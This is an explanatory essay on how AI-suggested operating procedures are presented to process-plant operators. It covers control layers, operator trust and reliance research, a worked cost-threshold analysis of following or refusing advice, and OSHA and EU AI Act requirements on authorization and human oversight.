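# Explaining AI-suggested operating procedures to the operators of process plants

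## What is an AI-suggested operating procedure, and who carries it out?

An operating procedure is an ordered set of steps, often with target values, for bringing a plant from one state to another, such as from cold to running or from one grade of product to the next. Engineers write most procedures in advance. An AI-suggested operating procedure is one that software has picked or worked out for the current situation. Process plants include chemical works, refineries, power stations and paper mills. In most of them, the operator, who watches the plant and changes its settings from a control room, still decides whether to carry out the steps.

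### The control room

*Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) explains an operator's work using a distillation column that separates methanol from water. The mixture enters a tall vessel, where a heater called the reboiler boils the liquid at the bottom. The rising vapour grows richer in methanol, which boils at a lower temperature than water, and a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest runs back down as reflux, which cools the column. Measuring purity takes a sample and a laboratory analysis, so the operator infers it from thermometers. At constant pressure, a cooler top means purer methanol and a hotter bottom means purer water. When the temperatures drift, the operator changes the heating or the reflux before the product goes out of specification.

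Most of the minute-by-minute adjustment is automatic. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic unit, the control loop, in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. A sensor sends a measurement to a controller, the controller compares it with a set point (the value at which the loop tries to hold the measurement), and an actuator such as a valve moves accordingly. The usual controller, a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, computes the valve movement from the present error, the error accumulated so far and the speed at which the error is changing. It uses almost no chemistry and assumes only that moving the valve one way pushes the measurement one way. For scale, the simulated vinyl acetate plant in NEC's *New Logical Thinking AI Can Help Optimize Social Infrastructure Management* has 107 sensors, 45 PID controllers and 31 valves.

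Large continuous plants often have model predictive control (MPC) as a second layer above these loops. An MPC program uses a model of the plant to forecast its behavior a fixed number of steps ahead. It searches for the moves that minimize some measure, such as distance from the target, over those steps while staying within a set of limits. It makes only the first move, takes new measurements and starts again.

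Alarms alert the operator to a deviation that needs timely action. HSE, the British safety regulator, advises plants to keep alarms few enough for a person to act on, because a serious disturbance can set off a flood of them. According to its guidance, designers typically assume that even in a well-designed system, an operator who must respond will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may claim a failure rate of one in a hundred.

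For that reason, a separate protection system backs up the operator. Trips detect when the plant has passed a safe limit and bring it to a safe state. Interlocks block actions that could cause a hazard, whether a person or the control system attempts them. HSE requires protection and control to be independent enough that a shared fault does not disable both. These barriers guard against danger but not against bad product, so poor advice about reflux could spoil a day's methanol without triggering a trip or an interlock.

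### Where people still run the plant

Plants run with a high degree of autonomy during stable production, but they offer operators very little support during start-ups, shutdowns, transitions and upsets, when the work is hardest. Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, most of them researchers at the equipment maker ABB, point out this contradiction in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (2021).

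The reason lies mostly in the models. Close to a steady state, a plant responds roughly linearly to small changes, and a simple model forecasts it well. A column that is filling and heating up does not respond this way. Even the operator's rule of thumb linking temperature to purity assumes a constant pressure that the column has not yet reached. A start-up also has a definite beginning and end, as Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) note in *HOFLON*, so the task is to follow a good path rather than hold a value. Automated step sequences get the order right every time but cannot reproduce a complicated path between the steps. MPC can if it has an accurate model of the transition, and Durkin and colleagues cite polyethylene plants where it made grade changes 25 to 50% faster. Such models are expensive to build, and many plants have none. Meanwhile, a plant makes off-grade material throughout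 a grade change, so operators sometimes deliberately push set points past their final values to finish sooner, at some risk of breaking a limit.

Start-ups and shutdowns are also dangerous. The *Safety Digest* from the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, reports that the rate of process safety incidents is five times higher during start-up than during normal operation, a figure based on loss data from 1992. A 2010 study that the board also cites found that half of all refinery incidents occurred during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. When plants were preparing to restart after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the CSB warned them that during start-up many activities happen at once and people run many automatic systems by hand. Idle equipment can be dangerous too. In 2002, a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, had been idle for five weeks and staff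 believed it was isolated, but steam leaking through manual valves heated the 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene left inside. The chemical decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers.

Companies that want AI help with this work nearly always mention retirement. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2019), in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures*, expect a serious shortage of skilled operators in Japan. Durkin and colleagues add that much of what the older operators know was never written down. In a 2023 announcement by the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, a director of its customer ENEOS Materials listed the loss of experienced staff among the industry's severe challenges. The American supplier Honeywell makes the same argument for Experion Cognition, a platform it demonstrated at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces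 Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the platform should let less experienced operators run a plant with something like a veteran's knowledge and widen each operator's responsibilities. Another reason, according to Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, is that people in refineries and elsewhere can no longer keep up with the exceptions that automation leaves to them (Lichtenberg, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*, 2026).

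All of these people have a product or a method to offer, and they assert the shortage more than they measure it. The shortage is still plausible, and it creates a problem because the newcomers who most need the advice are the least able to judge it.

### Four kinds of output

"AI advice" covers several quite different things on an operator's screen. The methanol column can show all of them.

The simplest is a **diagnosis**. Suppose the temperatures in the column suddenly drop. Kubosawa and colleagues run a simulation alongside the real column and keep adjusting it until the two agree, which yields an estimate of how much heat the column is losing to the air. If that loss jumps during heavy rain, the rain explains it. If it jumps on a dry day, something may be wrong with the equipment. They note that a small error in the steam meter at the reboiler would upset the heat balance in the same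 way, and that if the program may adjust both the heat loss and the steam reading at once, the data can't show which is responsible. A diagnosis can also be ambiguous in its wording. *Distillation improvement opportunities part 6*, in The Chemical Engineer, points out that a "flooded" column can be one with too much liquid and vapour moving through it or one that has filled with liquid, which can happen during start-up, so an operator who reads only "flooding" can't tell which has happened.

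A **single set-point change**, such as raising the steam flow to the reboiler by 3%, goes one step further. The operator can understand it at a glance and usually reverse it, but its effects spread beyond one control loop. More heat at the bottom of the column also drives more water up, so the methanol at the top may become less pure unless the reflux rises too.

Software can also **choose among written procedures**. The plant probably has one procedure for when the column loses its cooling water and others for a lost feed or a stuck reflux valve, and the program has to bring up the right one. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues built such a system for a simulated formaldehyde plant (*Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support*, 2023). It is built around an influence diagram, a network of plant variables, possible failures, decisions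 and costs joined by probabilities. The program detects an anomaly and looks up the procedure attached to it. If there are several anomalies at once, it picks the procedure with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the current readings.

Where a step needs a number, the diagram gives a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 5 cubic metres an hour, and a separately trained program proposes an exact value. The screen shows the exact value if it falls inside the range, and otherwise shows only the range. The system also leaves the original procedure's troubleshooting steps off the screen, which saves reading time in an emergency but removes the checks the operator would have used to confirm the diagnosis.

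The most ambitious output is a **newly composed procedure with numerical values**. The operator asks for a different methanol purity and gets back a plan of what to change, when and by how much. Kubosawa and colleagues tested such a system on a real methanol column at a Mitsui Chemicals training centre. They sprayed the column with water to imitate a rainstorm, and the system corrected its plan as the column departed from the forecast. In their 2019 work, the same researchers, from the electronics company NEC and the Japanese research institute AIST, composed procedures for recovering from faults. They designed the system to also give reasons, because they believed operators would not adopt a procedure unless they were convinced of it.

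Two tools do most of the work behind composed procedures. A dynamic simulator is a physical model of a plant that computes how its state changes over time, by solving differential equations from a given starting point. Plants have long used simulators to train operators for start-ups and emergencies. Reinforcement learning is the training of a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. For the column, the reward might be higher the closer the purity comes to its target. The program tries an action, sees the result and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns measurements into actions. What it tries to maximise is the expected value of

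r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Because an untrained program makes bad moves, it normally practises on a simulator. Durkin and colleagues, who assume that no simulator exists, train theirs on records of past start-ups and grade changes instead. Training on records has a known weakness: the program tends to overrate actions that nobody ever tried, so they penalise moves that stray too far from the recorded ones.

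MPC works out its plan while the plant runs. A reinforcement learning program does its searching beforehand, and the result is often a neural network, which is a large set of numbers. The network can quickly return a good valve position, but it contains no written reason that the operator can look up.

### Advisory mode and closed loop

In advisory mode, the software recommends an action and the operator carries it out, while in closed loop the software adjusts the plant directly, without approval for each move. Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly, for any arrangement in which the output feeds back to the input, including an ordinary PID loop. Kotriwala and colleagues expected in 2021 that machine learning in the process industry would mostly provide advice and leave the decision to a person. Experion Cognition makes recommendations and also takes some decisions automatically.

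One column has gone from the first mode to the second. At the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. They had to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, which neither PID nor advanced control had managed. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of conference coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, describes how engineers trained a program on a simulator. For six months, operators reviewed its recommended settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The program then took over the valves within fixed limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the program off. It first ran for 35 days in early 2022 and has now been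 in use for more than four years. Yokogawa reports a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. However, this is a continuous control task, and the result does not carry over directly to start-ups or faults.

Operators still had questions when the AI ran in closed loop. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during those 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

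Those calls show why it helps to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an operator's belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is what the operator does with the advice, regardless of that belief. The operators who phoned had doubts but left the program running, so they relied on it without much trust. Another operator might trust a system but override it because the shift supervisor dislikes it.

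Overreliance means following wrong advice, and disuse means ignoring or switching off a system whose advice is good, as can happen when operators lose confidence in MPC and deactivate it. Both are judgements made in hindsight. When the operator of the methanol column sees a recommendation to raise the steam flow, they do not know whether refusing it would be disuse or good sense.

### What an operator may want explained

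An explanation is supposed to help with that decision, and it might cover three things. The first is what is wrong, in this case that the column is losing heat because of the rain and the steam meter is sound. The second is why the procedure calls for more steam instead of less feed, and for 3% instead of 10%. The third is what will happen next, which here is that the bottom temperature should recover within, say, twenty minutes, while the top purity dips slightly before recovering. The influence diagram of Mietkiewicz and colleagues is used for three matching tasks, which are to detect anomalies, determine the best decision and predict the future state of the plant.

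A system can be good at one of these and poor at another. It can diagnose a fault correctly and still propose the wrong remedy, and a trained network can propose an excellent remedy without any diagnosis. The operator can check a diagnosis against other instruments or send someone to look at the meter. The operator can also compare a forecast with later thermometer readings, but by then the steam valve has already moved. The reason for choosing one action over another is the hardest to check from the control room, because the alternatives are never tried.

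## Why would an operator refuse advice that is probably right?

The people who build these systems mostly treat it as common sense that operators will not adopt a procedure unless they are convinced of it. Kubosawa and colleagues state this in their introduction without citing any evidence. Their experiment could not have tested it. Their program worked out the set points, but the researchers did the planning step that should have supplied the reasons by hand, and they left an evaluation with plant operators for later. Kotriwala and colleagues are more careful, listing the need for explanations as a thesis that still requires empirical validation. They argue by analogy that because operators already switch off MPC when they lose confidence in it, they will very likely do the same with machine learning that offers no explanations.

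It is safer to treat the claim as a hypothesis with two parts. The first is that unconvinced operators refuse advice. The doubtful operators at Yokkaichi did not refuse, but the program there was already moving the valves, so doing nothing meant relying on it. In advisory mode, a doubtful operator who does nothing has refused the advice. The second part is that reasons are what convince operators, but a long run of good results might convince them just as well.

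Operators do refuse automation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, cites Shoshana Zuboff's field studies of the 1980s, in which some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers. One operator told Zuboff about judging a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and feeling uncomfortable away from them. The operator's complaint was as much about losing a way to check the plant as about the machine.

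### What following and refusing are worth

Lopsided stakes can explain a refusal without any psychology. Call G what the plant gains when the operator follows correct advice instead of refusing it, and L what it loses when the operator follows wrong advice. If the advice is right with probability p, following it is worth on average

pG − (1 − p)L

Refusing is worth nothing either way, so following pays only when

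p > L / (G + L)

Suppose a program proposes a faster way to start up the methanol column. If the proposal is right, the plant saves a few hours of production, worth $20,000. If it is wrong, the column floods, and the damage and lost output cost $2,000,000. These figures are invented, but a hundredfold gap between the gain from a quicker start-up and the loss from a wrecked column is plausible. To break even on average, the advice must be right with a probability of 2,000,000 / 2,020,000, or about 0.990. Following advice that is right 97% of the time would lose an average of $40,600 each time. The operator should therefore decline, even though 97 out of 100 refusals will look mistaken afterwards.

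Now give the operator a check, such as a second instrument or a call to an experienced colleague, that passes 95% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice. By Bayes' rule, advice that passes is right with probability

(0.97 × 0.95) / (0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.10) ≈ 0.997

This is above the threshold, so following the advice now pays. Following only the recommendations that pass the check is worth an average of about $12,400 per recommendation, counting those the operator refuses. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the operator would still refuse about 76, of which about 49 would have been right. Most of the advice that even a good checker refuses is therefore right, and anyone who counted the refusals in hindsight would classify most of them as disuse.

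Odds make it easier to see how good the check has to be. Before the check, the odds that the advice is right are about 32 to 1, and following it is worthwhile only at 100 to 1 or better. Passing the check multiplies the odds by the pass rate for right advice divided by the pass rate for wrong advice. Here that ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, and anything above about 3.1 would have been enough. An explanation that persuades the operator of 95% of right advice and 90% of wrong advice multiplies the odds by less than 1.06, so following the advice still isn't worthwhile, even if the operator feels thoroughly convinced. Being convinced helps only if wrong advice is noticeably less convincing than right advice, a condition missing from the hypothesis.

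The operator also needs evidence for the 97% figure. To be 95% confident that a program errs less than once in a hundred times, an operator would need to see about 300 correct recommendations in a row. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, as on the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, that would take just over three days, though neighbouring adjustments are not really independent tests. At two start-ups a year, it would take 150 years. A track record can therefore provide enough evidence for routine control, but for rare procedures the operator needs some other kind.

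The calculation leaves out the costs of checking and of refusing. In this example, checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $12,400 per recommendation, and a delay during a fast upset could easily cost more. If the plant is already in trouble and doing nothing costs N, the threshold for following the advice drops to (L − N) / (G + L). With N at $500,000, the threshold is about 0.74, so the operator should follow advice that is 97% likely to be right without waiting for a check. That assumes the advice is still right 97% of the time in an emergency, which is doubtful because emergencies are rare in the records such programs learn from.

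Blame also gives the operator different stakes from the plant's. The company keeps the $20,000, while the operator has to explain the flooded column, whatever the law says about responsibility. This raises the operator's threshold for following the advice above 0.990. Blame could also lower the threshold if the system logs refusals and the operator expects to answer for one after an accident.

### Experiments with a simulated milk plant

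The founding experiments on trust in automation used a simulated milk pasteurization plant to study whether people would leave a pump to an automatic controller or run it by hand. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the simulation and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes on to the output vat, colder milk returns for another pass, and hotter milk is burnt and wasted. The participant sets the steam by hand, chooses between manual and automatic control of the pump, and tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the first vat run empty.

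Muir and Moray reported the experiment that Jieun Lee later repeated in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). They trained six male engineering students, then introduced faults in a pump and its display. The pump either delivered the requested flow exactly, missed it by a constant proportion or missed it by a random amount. The display either showed the flow correctly or had one of the same two kinds of error. The students rated their trust after each run.

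Trust was highest with an accurate pump, lower with a constant error and lowest with a random one, and the display errors had the same effect. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it did not affect production. The students used the automation when they trusted it and took manual control when they did not. They also watched it less when they trusted it. On average, they left the pump in automatic mode only about 12% of the time.

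*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a 2003 review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports that a bad display lowered the students' trust in the same pump's competent control, but not in similar, independent equipment. An operator who catches one wrong diagnosis from an advisory system might likewise discount its set points, even if those are fine.

In their 1992 experiments with the plant, John Lee and Neville Moray found that a fault lowers trust over several trials and that trust then recovers gradually, without fully returning to its earlier level. The effect of a single fault shrinks roughly exponentially. If trust first falls by D, a drop of about Dφⁿ remains after n further trials, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ were 0.7, about a third of the drop would remain after three trials.

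In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992), participants tended towards manual control when their reported confidence in controlling by hand exceeded their trust in the automation, and towards automatic control when it was lower. Trust alone did not predict who would take over by hand, but a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing preference for manual or automatic control explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers.

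This fits the earlier calculation once refusing is no longer valued at zero. An operator who refuses advice usually does something else instead, and self-confidence is an estimate of how well that will go. The estimate can be badly wrong. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people were more confident in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

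Jieun Lee's replications suggest that the details are less settled. Twelve male students took part in the first, but three let the vat run empty and were left out of the analysis. The other nine left the pump in automatic mode for about 64% of the time. In a second replication, men and women from engineering courses did so for 27% of the time. Lee suggests that people now find automation more ordinary than they did in the 1980s. That may be true, but reliance differed by more than a factor of two between two groups of students on practically the same plant, so the amount of reliance in any one of these experiments does not tell us much about operators elsewhere.

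Self-confidence had a modest effect in the same direction as before. Participants used automatic control 26% of the time when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, and 36% of the time when it was lower.

More troublingly, errors in the display lowered overall trust in both replications, while errors in the pump's control did not reliably lower it. In the second, a constant control error cut the average score from about 90 to 84 with no matching fall in trust. Participants judged the automation by what they saw on the screen, even when the problem was in the pump. If operators judge advice the same way, a tidy explanation could make them trust a procedure more without making the procedure any better.

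All of these participants were students, and a mistake wasted some milk. The experiments support the idea that trust and self-confidence influence reliance, but they can't show how the risk of wrecking a column affects a working operator's decision.

### Misuse, disuse and miscalibrated trust

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field its vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They distinguished disuse, or underuse, from misuse, or overreliance, and from abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result. The concept of abuse moves some of the responsibility for disuse away from the operator. For example, an operator may ignore an alarm that keeps going off for no reason, but the fault for the false alarms lies with whoever set it up.

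False alarms are one of their main explanations for disuse. When faults are rare, even a detector that is good by most standards can give mostly false alarms. If a fault is present in one reading out of 1,000, and the detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of normal readings, only about 9% of its alarms are real. An operator who ignores an alarm will usually be right. An advisory system that starts from an automatic diagnosis has the same problem, because a sound remedy for a fault that isn't there is still wrong advice.

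Lee and See shifted attention from how much operators trust a system to how well their trust matches its capability, which they call calibration. Trust that exceeds the system's capability leads to misuse, and too little trust leads to disuse. Trust should also be specific. An operator might reasonably trust a program's advice on reflux during steady production and distrust it during a start-up.

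Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust: what the automation has done so far (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it for (purpose). The hypothesis that operators need reasons is about process. But Lee and See argue that trust is sturdier when it has several bases, and performance can convince an operator who understands nothing about the method. In the milk plant, Muir and Moray found that early trust rested on faith that the automation would cope with new situations. Jieun Lee's replications found that it rested on dependability, whether participants could count on the pump to do its job.

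Lee and See also observe that an operator who distrusts a system does not use it, so sees little of what it can do and has no reason to trust it more. This problem is worst with automation that acts directly, because people can watch it perform only by letting it act. Advisory mode partly avoids the problem because the screen shows the recommendation whether or not the operator follows it. The operator can compare the recommendation with his or her own move, but does not learn what a rejected recommendation would have done.

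Some of the review's findings suggest that operators can accept flawed systems without a full explanation of how they work. Small faults with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant error, and people relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. In an example from the EUROCONTROL review, air traffic controllers came to rely on an alert for aircraft on conflicting courses, despite its known reliability problems, because they understood its limits and saw the benefit. Telling plant operators plainly when a program tends to go wrong might therefore help as much as giving a reason for each recommendation.

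Lee and See report that different experiments put the reliability below which people give up on automation at 90%, 70% and 60%, and they conclude that no single figure holds. All three are well below the 99% in the worked example. This would be expected if people tolerate more errors when errors do less harm, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, so they do not establish that explanation.

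### The skill needed to check

Catching 90% of wrong advice takes skill, and operators can lose that skill when a plant is automated. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using industrial processes as her main example. Operators learn to control a plant by controlling it and seeing what happens. Once a computer takes over, they lose practice, and the next generation may never acquire the skill. Yet operators have to step in mostly when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant normally.

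Her second point bears more directly on advice. A company installs a computer to make decisions because it expects the computer to decide better or faster than a person and to take more into account, but it then asks a person to judge whether those decisions are right. The person does not have time to redo the calculation and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

In the worked example, the operator's check passed 10% of wrong advice. If lack of practice raised that to 40%, advice that passed would be right with probability 0.987, and the operator would do better to refuse it, even though the software had not changed. Refusing becomes the better choice once the check passes more than about 31% of wrong advice. An operator who does not notice the loss of skill will keep following the advice, which is overreliance.

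Bainbridge made her argument without an experiment, and later evidence covers only parts of it. Lee and See cite studies in which people with several tasks missed failures of highly reliable automation, and experienced pilots did no better. People whose only task was to monitor caught almost all failures. In a flight simulation, handing one monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes substantially improved their later detection of failures. These results concern attention more than the slow loss of skill. Moray objected to calling people complacent for missing such failures, because it is rational to check something less often when it rarely fails, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some faults.

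Plants can also use training simulators to maintain operators' skills, so the decline is not inevitable. But companies cite retirements as a reason for buying AI advice, and the people retiring are the ones who learned by running the plant manually. The advice also leaves their replacements with fewer decisions to practise on.

### Advice that differs from the expert's own solution

Skilled people may also refuse advice because they would have done it differently. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested this with 16 professional air traffic controllers. When two aircraft are on course to come too close, a controller can often choose among several safe ways of separating them. In a simulation, software recommended solutions that did or did not match the controller's own way of separating aircraft. Controllers accepted the matching advice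 more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

Controllers sometimes even rejected their own earlier solutions when they mistakenly believed that these came from automation. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, the same researchers studied 14 controllers to examine three possible causes: controllers may not solve the same problem the same way twice, they may judge a machine's advice by a different standard from a person's, or the display may present the solution in a way that does not suit them. These causes call for different remedies. Giving better reasons might help if controllers are biased towards advice from people, but it would not help a controller who simply has a different preference today.

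The effect is not firmly established. In *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), nine trainee controllers more often accepted solutions that matched their own way of working. The difference was about as large as in earlier studies but was not statistically significant. With so few people, a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance, and trainees may not yet have a settled way of working.

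Refusing advice because it differs from one's own solution is a form of checking, though it can look like stubbornness. If a competent operator and a program independently reach the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right. But the check mostly passes advice the operator had already thought of, and so needed least, and it rejects any procedure that is better than the operator's own.

The parallel with process plants is closer for routine adjustments than for rare procedures. Controllers handle conflicts constantly, which gives them time to develop a personal style, and the alternatives they reject are often just as safe. A plant operator may go through a given start-up only once a year and have no preferred way of doing it. The experiments with controllers make the phone calls at Yokkaichi easier to understand, but Yokogawa's account doesn't report any test of whether a more familiar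 strategy would have prevented them.

One remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the advice. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes two online experiments that tried this, each with 90 participants. Each participant played a commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first reviewed satellite positions, dust storms and the entry angle, while others went straight to the charts of the proposed landing path. Everyone gave a judgement, saw the computer's, and then made a final decision. In the second experiment, the computer's judgement of the landing path was right only 60% of the time and failed under a specific condition unknown to the participants.

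Participants who saw the background information first made better decisions, both before and after seeing the advice, and were better at telling where the computer went wrong. The background information gave them a better way to check the program's advice, although no one had been told how the program worked. However, the participants were not experts and had no time limit, whereas an operator in the middle of an upset doesn't have time to check the advice this way and often lacks the readings to do so.

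Tests from 2025 and 2026 in which working operators use real procedures with real stakes are hard to find. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how feedback affects trust and self-confidence, the two attitudes from the milk plant, when the reliability of automation changes over time. A direct test of the threshold would have to vary the consequences of an error while holding the advice's accuracy fixed, and measure whether experienced operators refuse more often when the consequences are worse.

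## What do safety rules require before an operator acts on new advice?

At a plant that handles dangerous chemicals, an operator may take a step only if someone has authorized it, usually long before the shift began. Being convinced that the step is right is not enough. The safety rules deal much more with authorization than with what the operator believes.

### Authorization in advance

The main American rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, which OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, issued in 1992. The eCFR text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers processes that hold more than a listed quantity of certain chemicals. It also covers processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, with exceptions such as ordinary storage tanks. That weight of methanol fills less than six cubic metres, so a full-sized version of the methanol column could easily qualify.

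The employer must write operating procedures for every phase, including the first start-up, normal and temporary operation, emergencies, shutdowns, and restarts after maintenance or an emergency shutdown. The procedures must include operating limits, the consequences of operating outside them, and the steps to avoid or correct a deviation. The employer must certify each year that the procedures are current and accurate, and must train operators in them before they run the process and again at least every three years.

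Operators of these plants therefore already have a kind of explanation, written in advance by people who had time to think. It covers what happens if the column gets too hot, but not why a program recommends 3% more steam this afternoon.

A second part of the rule, management of change, requires the employer to follow a written process before changing the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, except when replacing something with an equivalent. That process must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any revisions to operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who must authorize it. The employer must also inform and train the affected operators before the changed process starts up.

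The technical basis gives the reason for a change, but the people who approve the change read it first. They may have days to study it and can ask an engineer to rerun the calculation, so a long explanation could be valuable to them even if it would be useless during an upset.

### When does advice become a change?

The rule doesn't mention software that composes procedures, so the requirements depend on what the advice would change. The most useful distinction is in OSHA's compliance guidance, a non-mandatory appendix. It says operators need flexibility to keep the plant safe within its established limits on pressure, temperature, flow and so on, but operating outside those limits requires review and approval through the management of change process.

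If the approved procedure for the methanol column lets the operator choose any steam flow between two values, a recommendation to raise the flow by 3% within that range needs no new review. If the recommended flow is above the range, the operator can't authorize it alone, even if the explanation on the screen is convincing. The same applies to pushing a set point past its final value to speed up a grade change, if that takes the plant past an approved limit.

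A newly composed procedure is harder to classify because every number in it can be within limits while the order of the steps is new. If an operator opens the steam to the reboiler before the cooling water to the condenser, both flows may be normal, but the vapour cannot condense and the pressure rises. The eCFR text counts modifying a procedure as a change, and the appendix includes temporary changes, to which it attributes a number of catastrophes. The most natural reading is that a new sequence needs review even if the plant will use it only once. An operator who chooses the order of steps where the written procedure leaves it open is not changing the procedure.

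The appendix also counts revisions to computer programs as changes, so installing an advisory program, or replacing its trained network with a newer one, would normally go through the same review process. A program that retrained itself every night would be very awkward to manage under this rule.

One practical solution is for reviewers to approve a range of values and a sequence of steps beforehand, and for the program to choose within them. The formaldehyde system of Mietkiewicz and colleagues would fit this approach, because it displays an exact value only when that value falls inside a range set by the procedure. This approach loses some of the advantage of composed procedures, since the best way to carry out a start-up may be one the reviewers did not consider.

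The conflict is sharpest during an upset. The section on management of change has no exception for emergencies, and a new rescue procedure could arrive when nobody has time to review it. The employer can set up a quick approval route, since OSHA specifies what the review must consider but not how long it must take. The appendix suggests that a checklist reviewed by an authorized person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, but a new way of rescuing a column is unlikely to qualify. The operator's safer option is usually the approved emergency shutdown, even if the plant could probably keep running as the program advises.

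In the same appendix, OSHA comes closest to requiring an explanation of software. Where computers control the process, the operating instructions need to describe "the logic of the software", because it may not otherwise be apparent to the operator. An engineer can describe the logic of a sequence of if-then steps, but may only be able to describe a neural network's inputs, goal and limits, which would not explain any particular recommendation.

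### What the EU AI Act adds, and for which plants

The EU AI Act comes closer to giving operators a right to understand advice, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the supplier must make such a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances in which it could create a risk. They must also describe any features that help explain its output, but Article 13 does not require an explanation of every recommendation.

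Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

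Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. It excludes critical infrastructure, and it would not naturally cover a control-room operator anyway, because it concerns the people a decision is about.

Most process plants fall outside the relevant part of the high-risk list, which covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, manage road traffic, or supply water, gas, heating or electricity. A power station or a waterworks could be included, but the list does not name refineries, chemical works or paper mills. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's draft guidelines, the system must also be used by an organisation that its government has designated a "critical entity". If so, the same program could be high-risk at one power station but not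 at another.

A chemical plant could still come under the AI Act if the software is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an outside safety assessment. European chemical plants that hold large amounts of hazardous substances must also manage changes under the Seveso III directive, whatever the AI Act requires.

Both routes depend on what counts as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes software used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation and automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that saves steam on a well-protected column is probably excluded, but one that guides the start-up of a boiler could be dangerous when it is wrong, even if it is sold as an optimiser.

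The European Commission's draft examples do not settle whether software that advises operators is high-risk. On its *Critical Infrastructure* page, one high-risk example is software that detects anomalies in electricity grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. The page also gives examples that are not high-risk. One is software that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, which the Commission says only enriches the operator's decisions. Another is software that warns a control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads, because the Commission reasons that a false warning creates no outage.

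That is true until the operator acts on the advice. Treating the advice as harmless because a person decides assumes that the person will catch its errors, and the earlier experiments give plenty of reasons to doubt that. A persuasive explanation of a false warning would make the person even less likely to catch the error. The examples are drafts, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave any authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

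None of the duties for high-risk AI systems apply yet. According to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the list that includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. The original dates, before amendment, were in August 2026 and August 2027. McCann FitzGerald adds that infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

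The rules require much less for operators of systems that are not high-risk. Their employer must take measures to help staff understand AI, but since the amendment it does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

### Guidance on checking the advice

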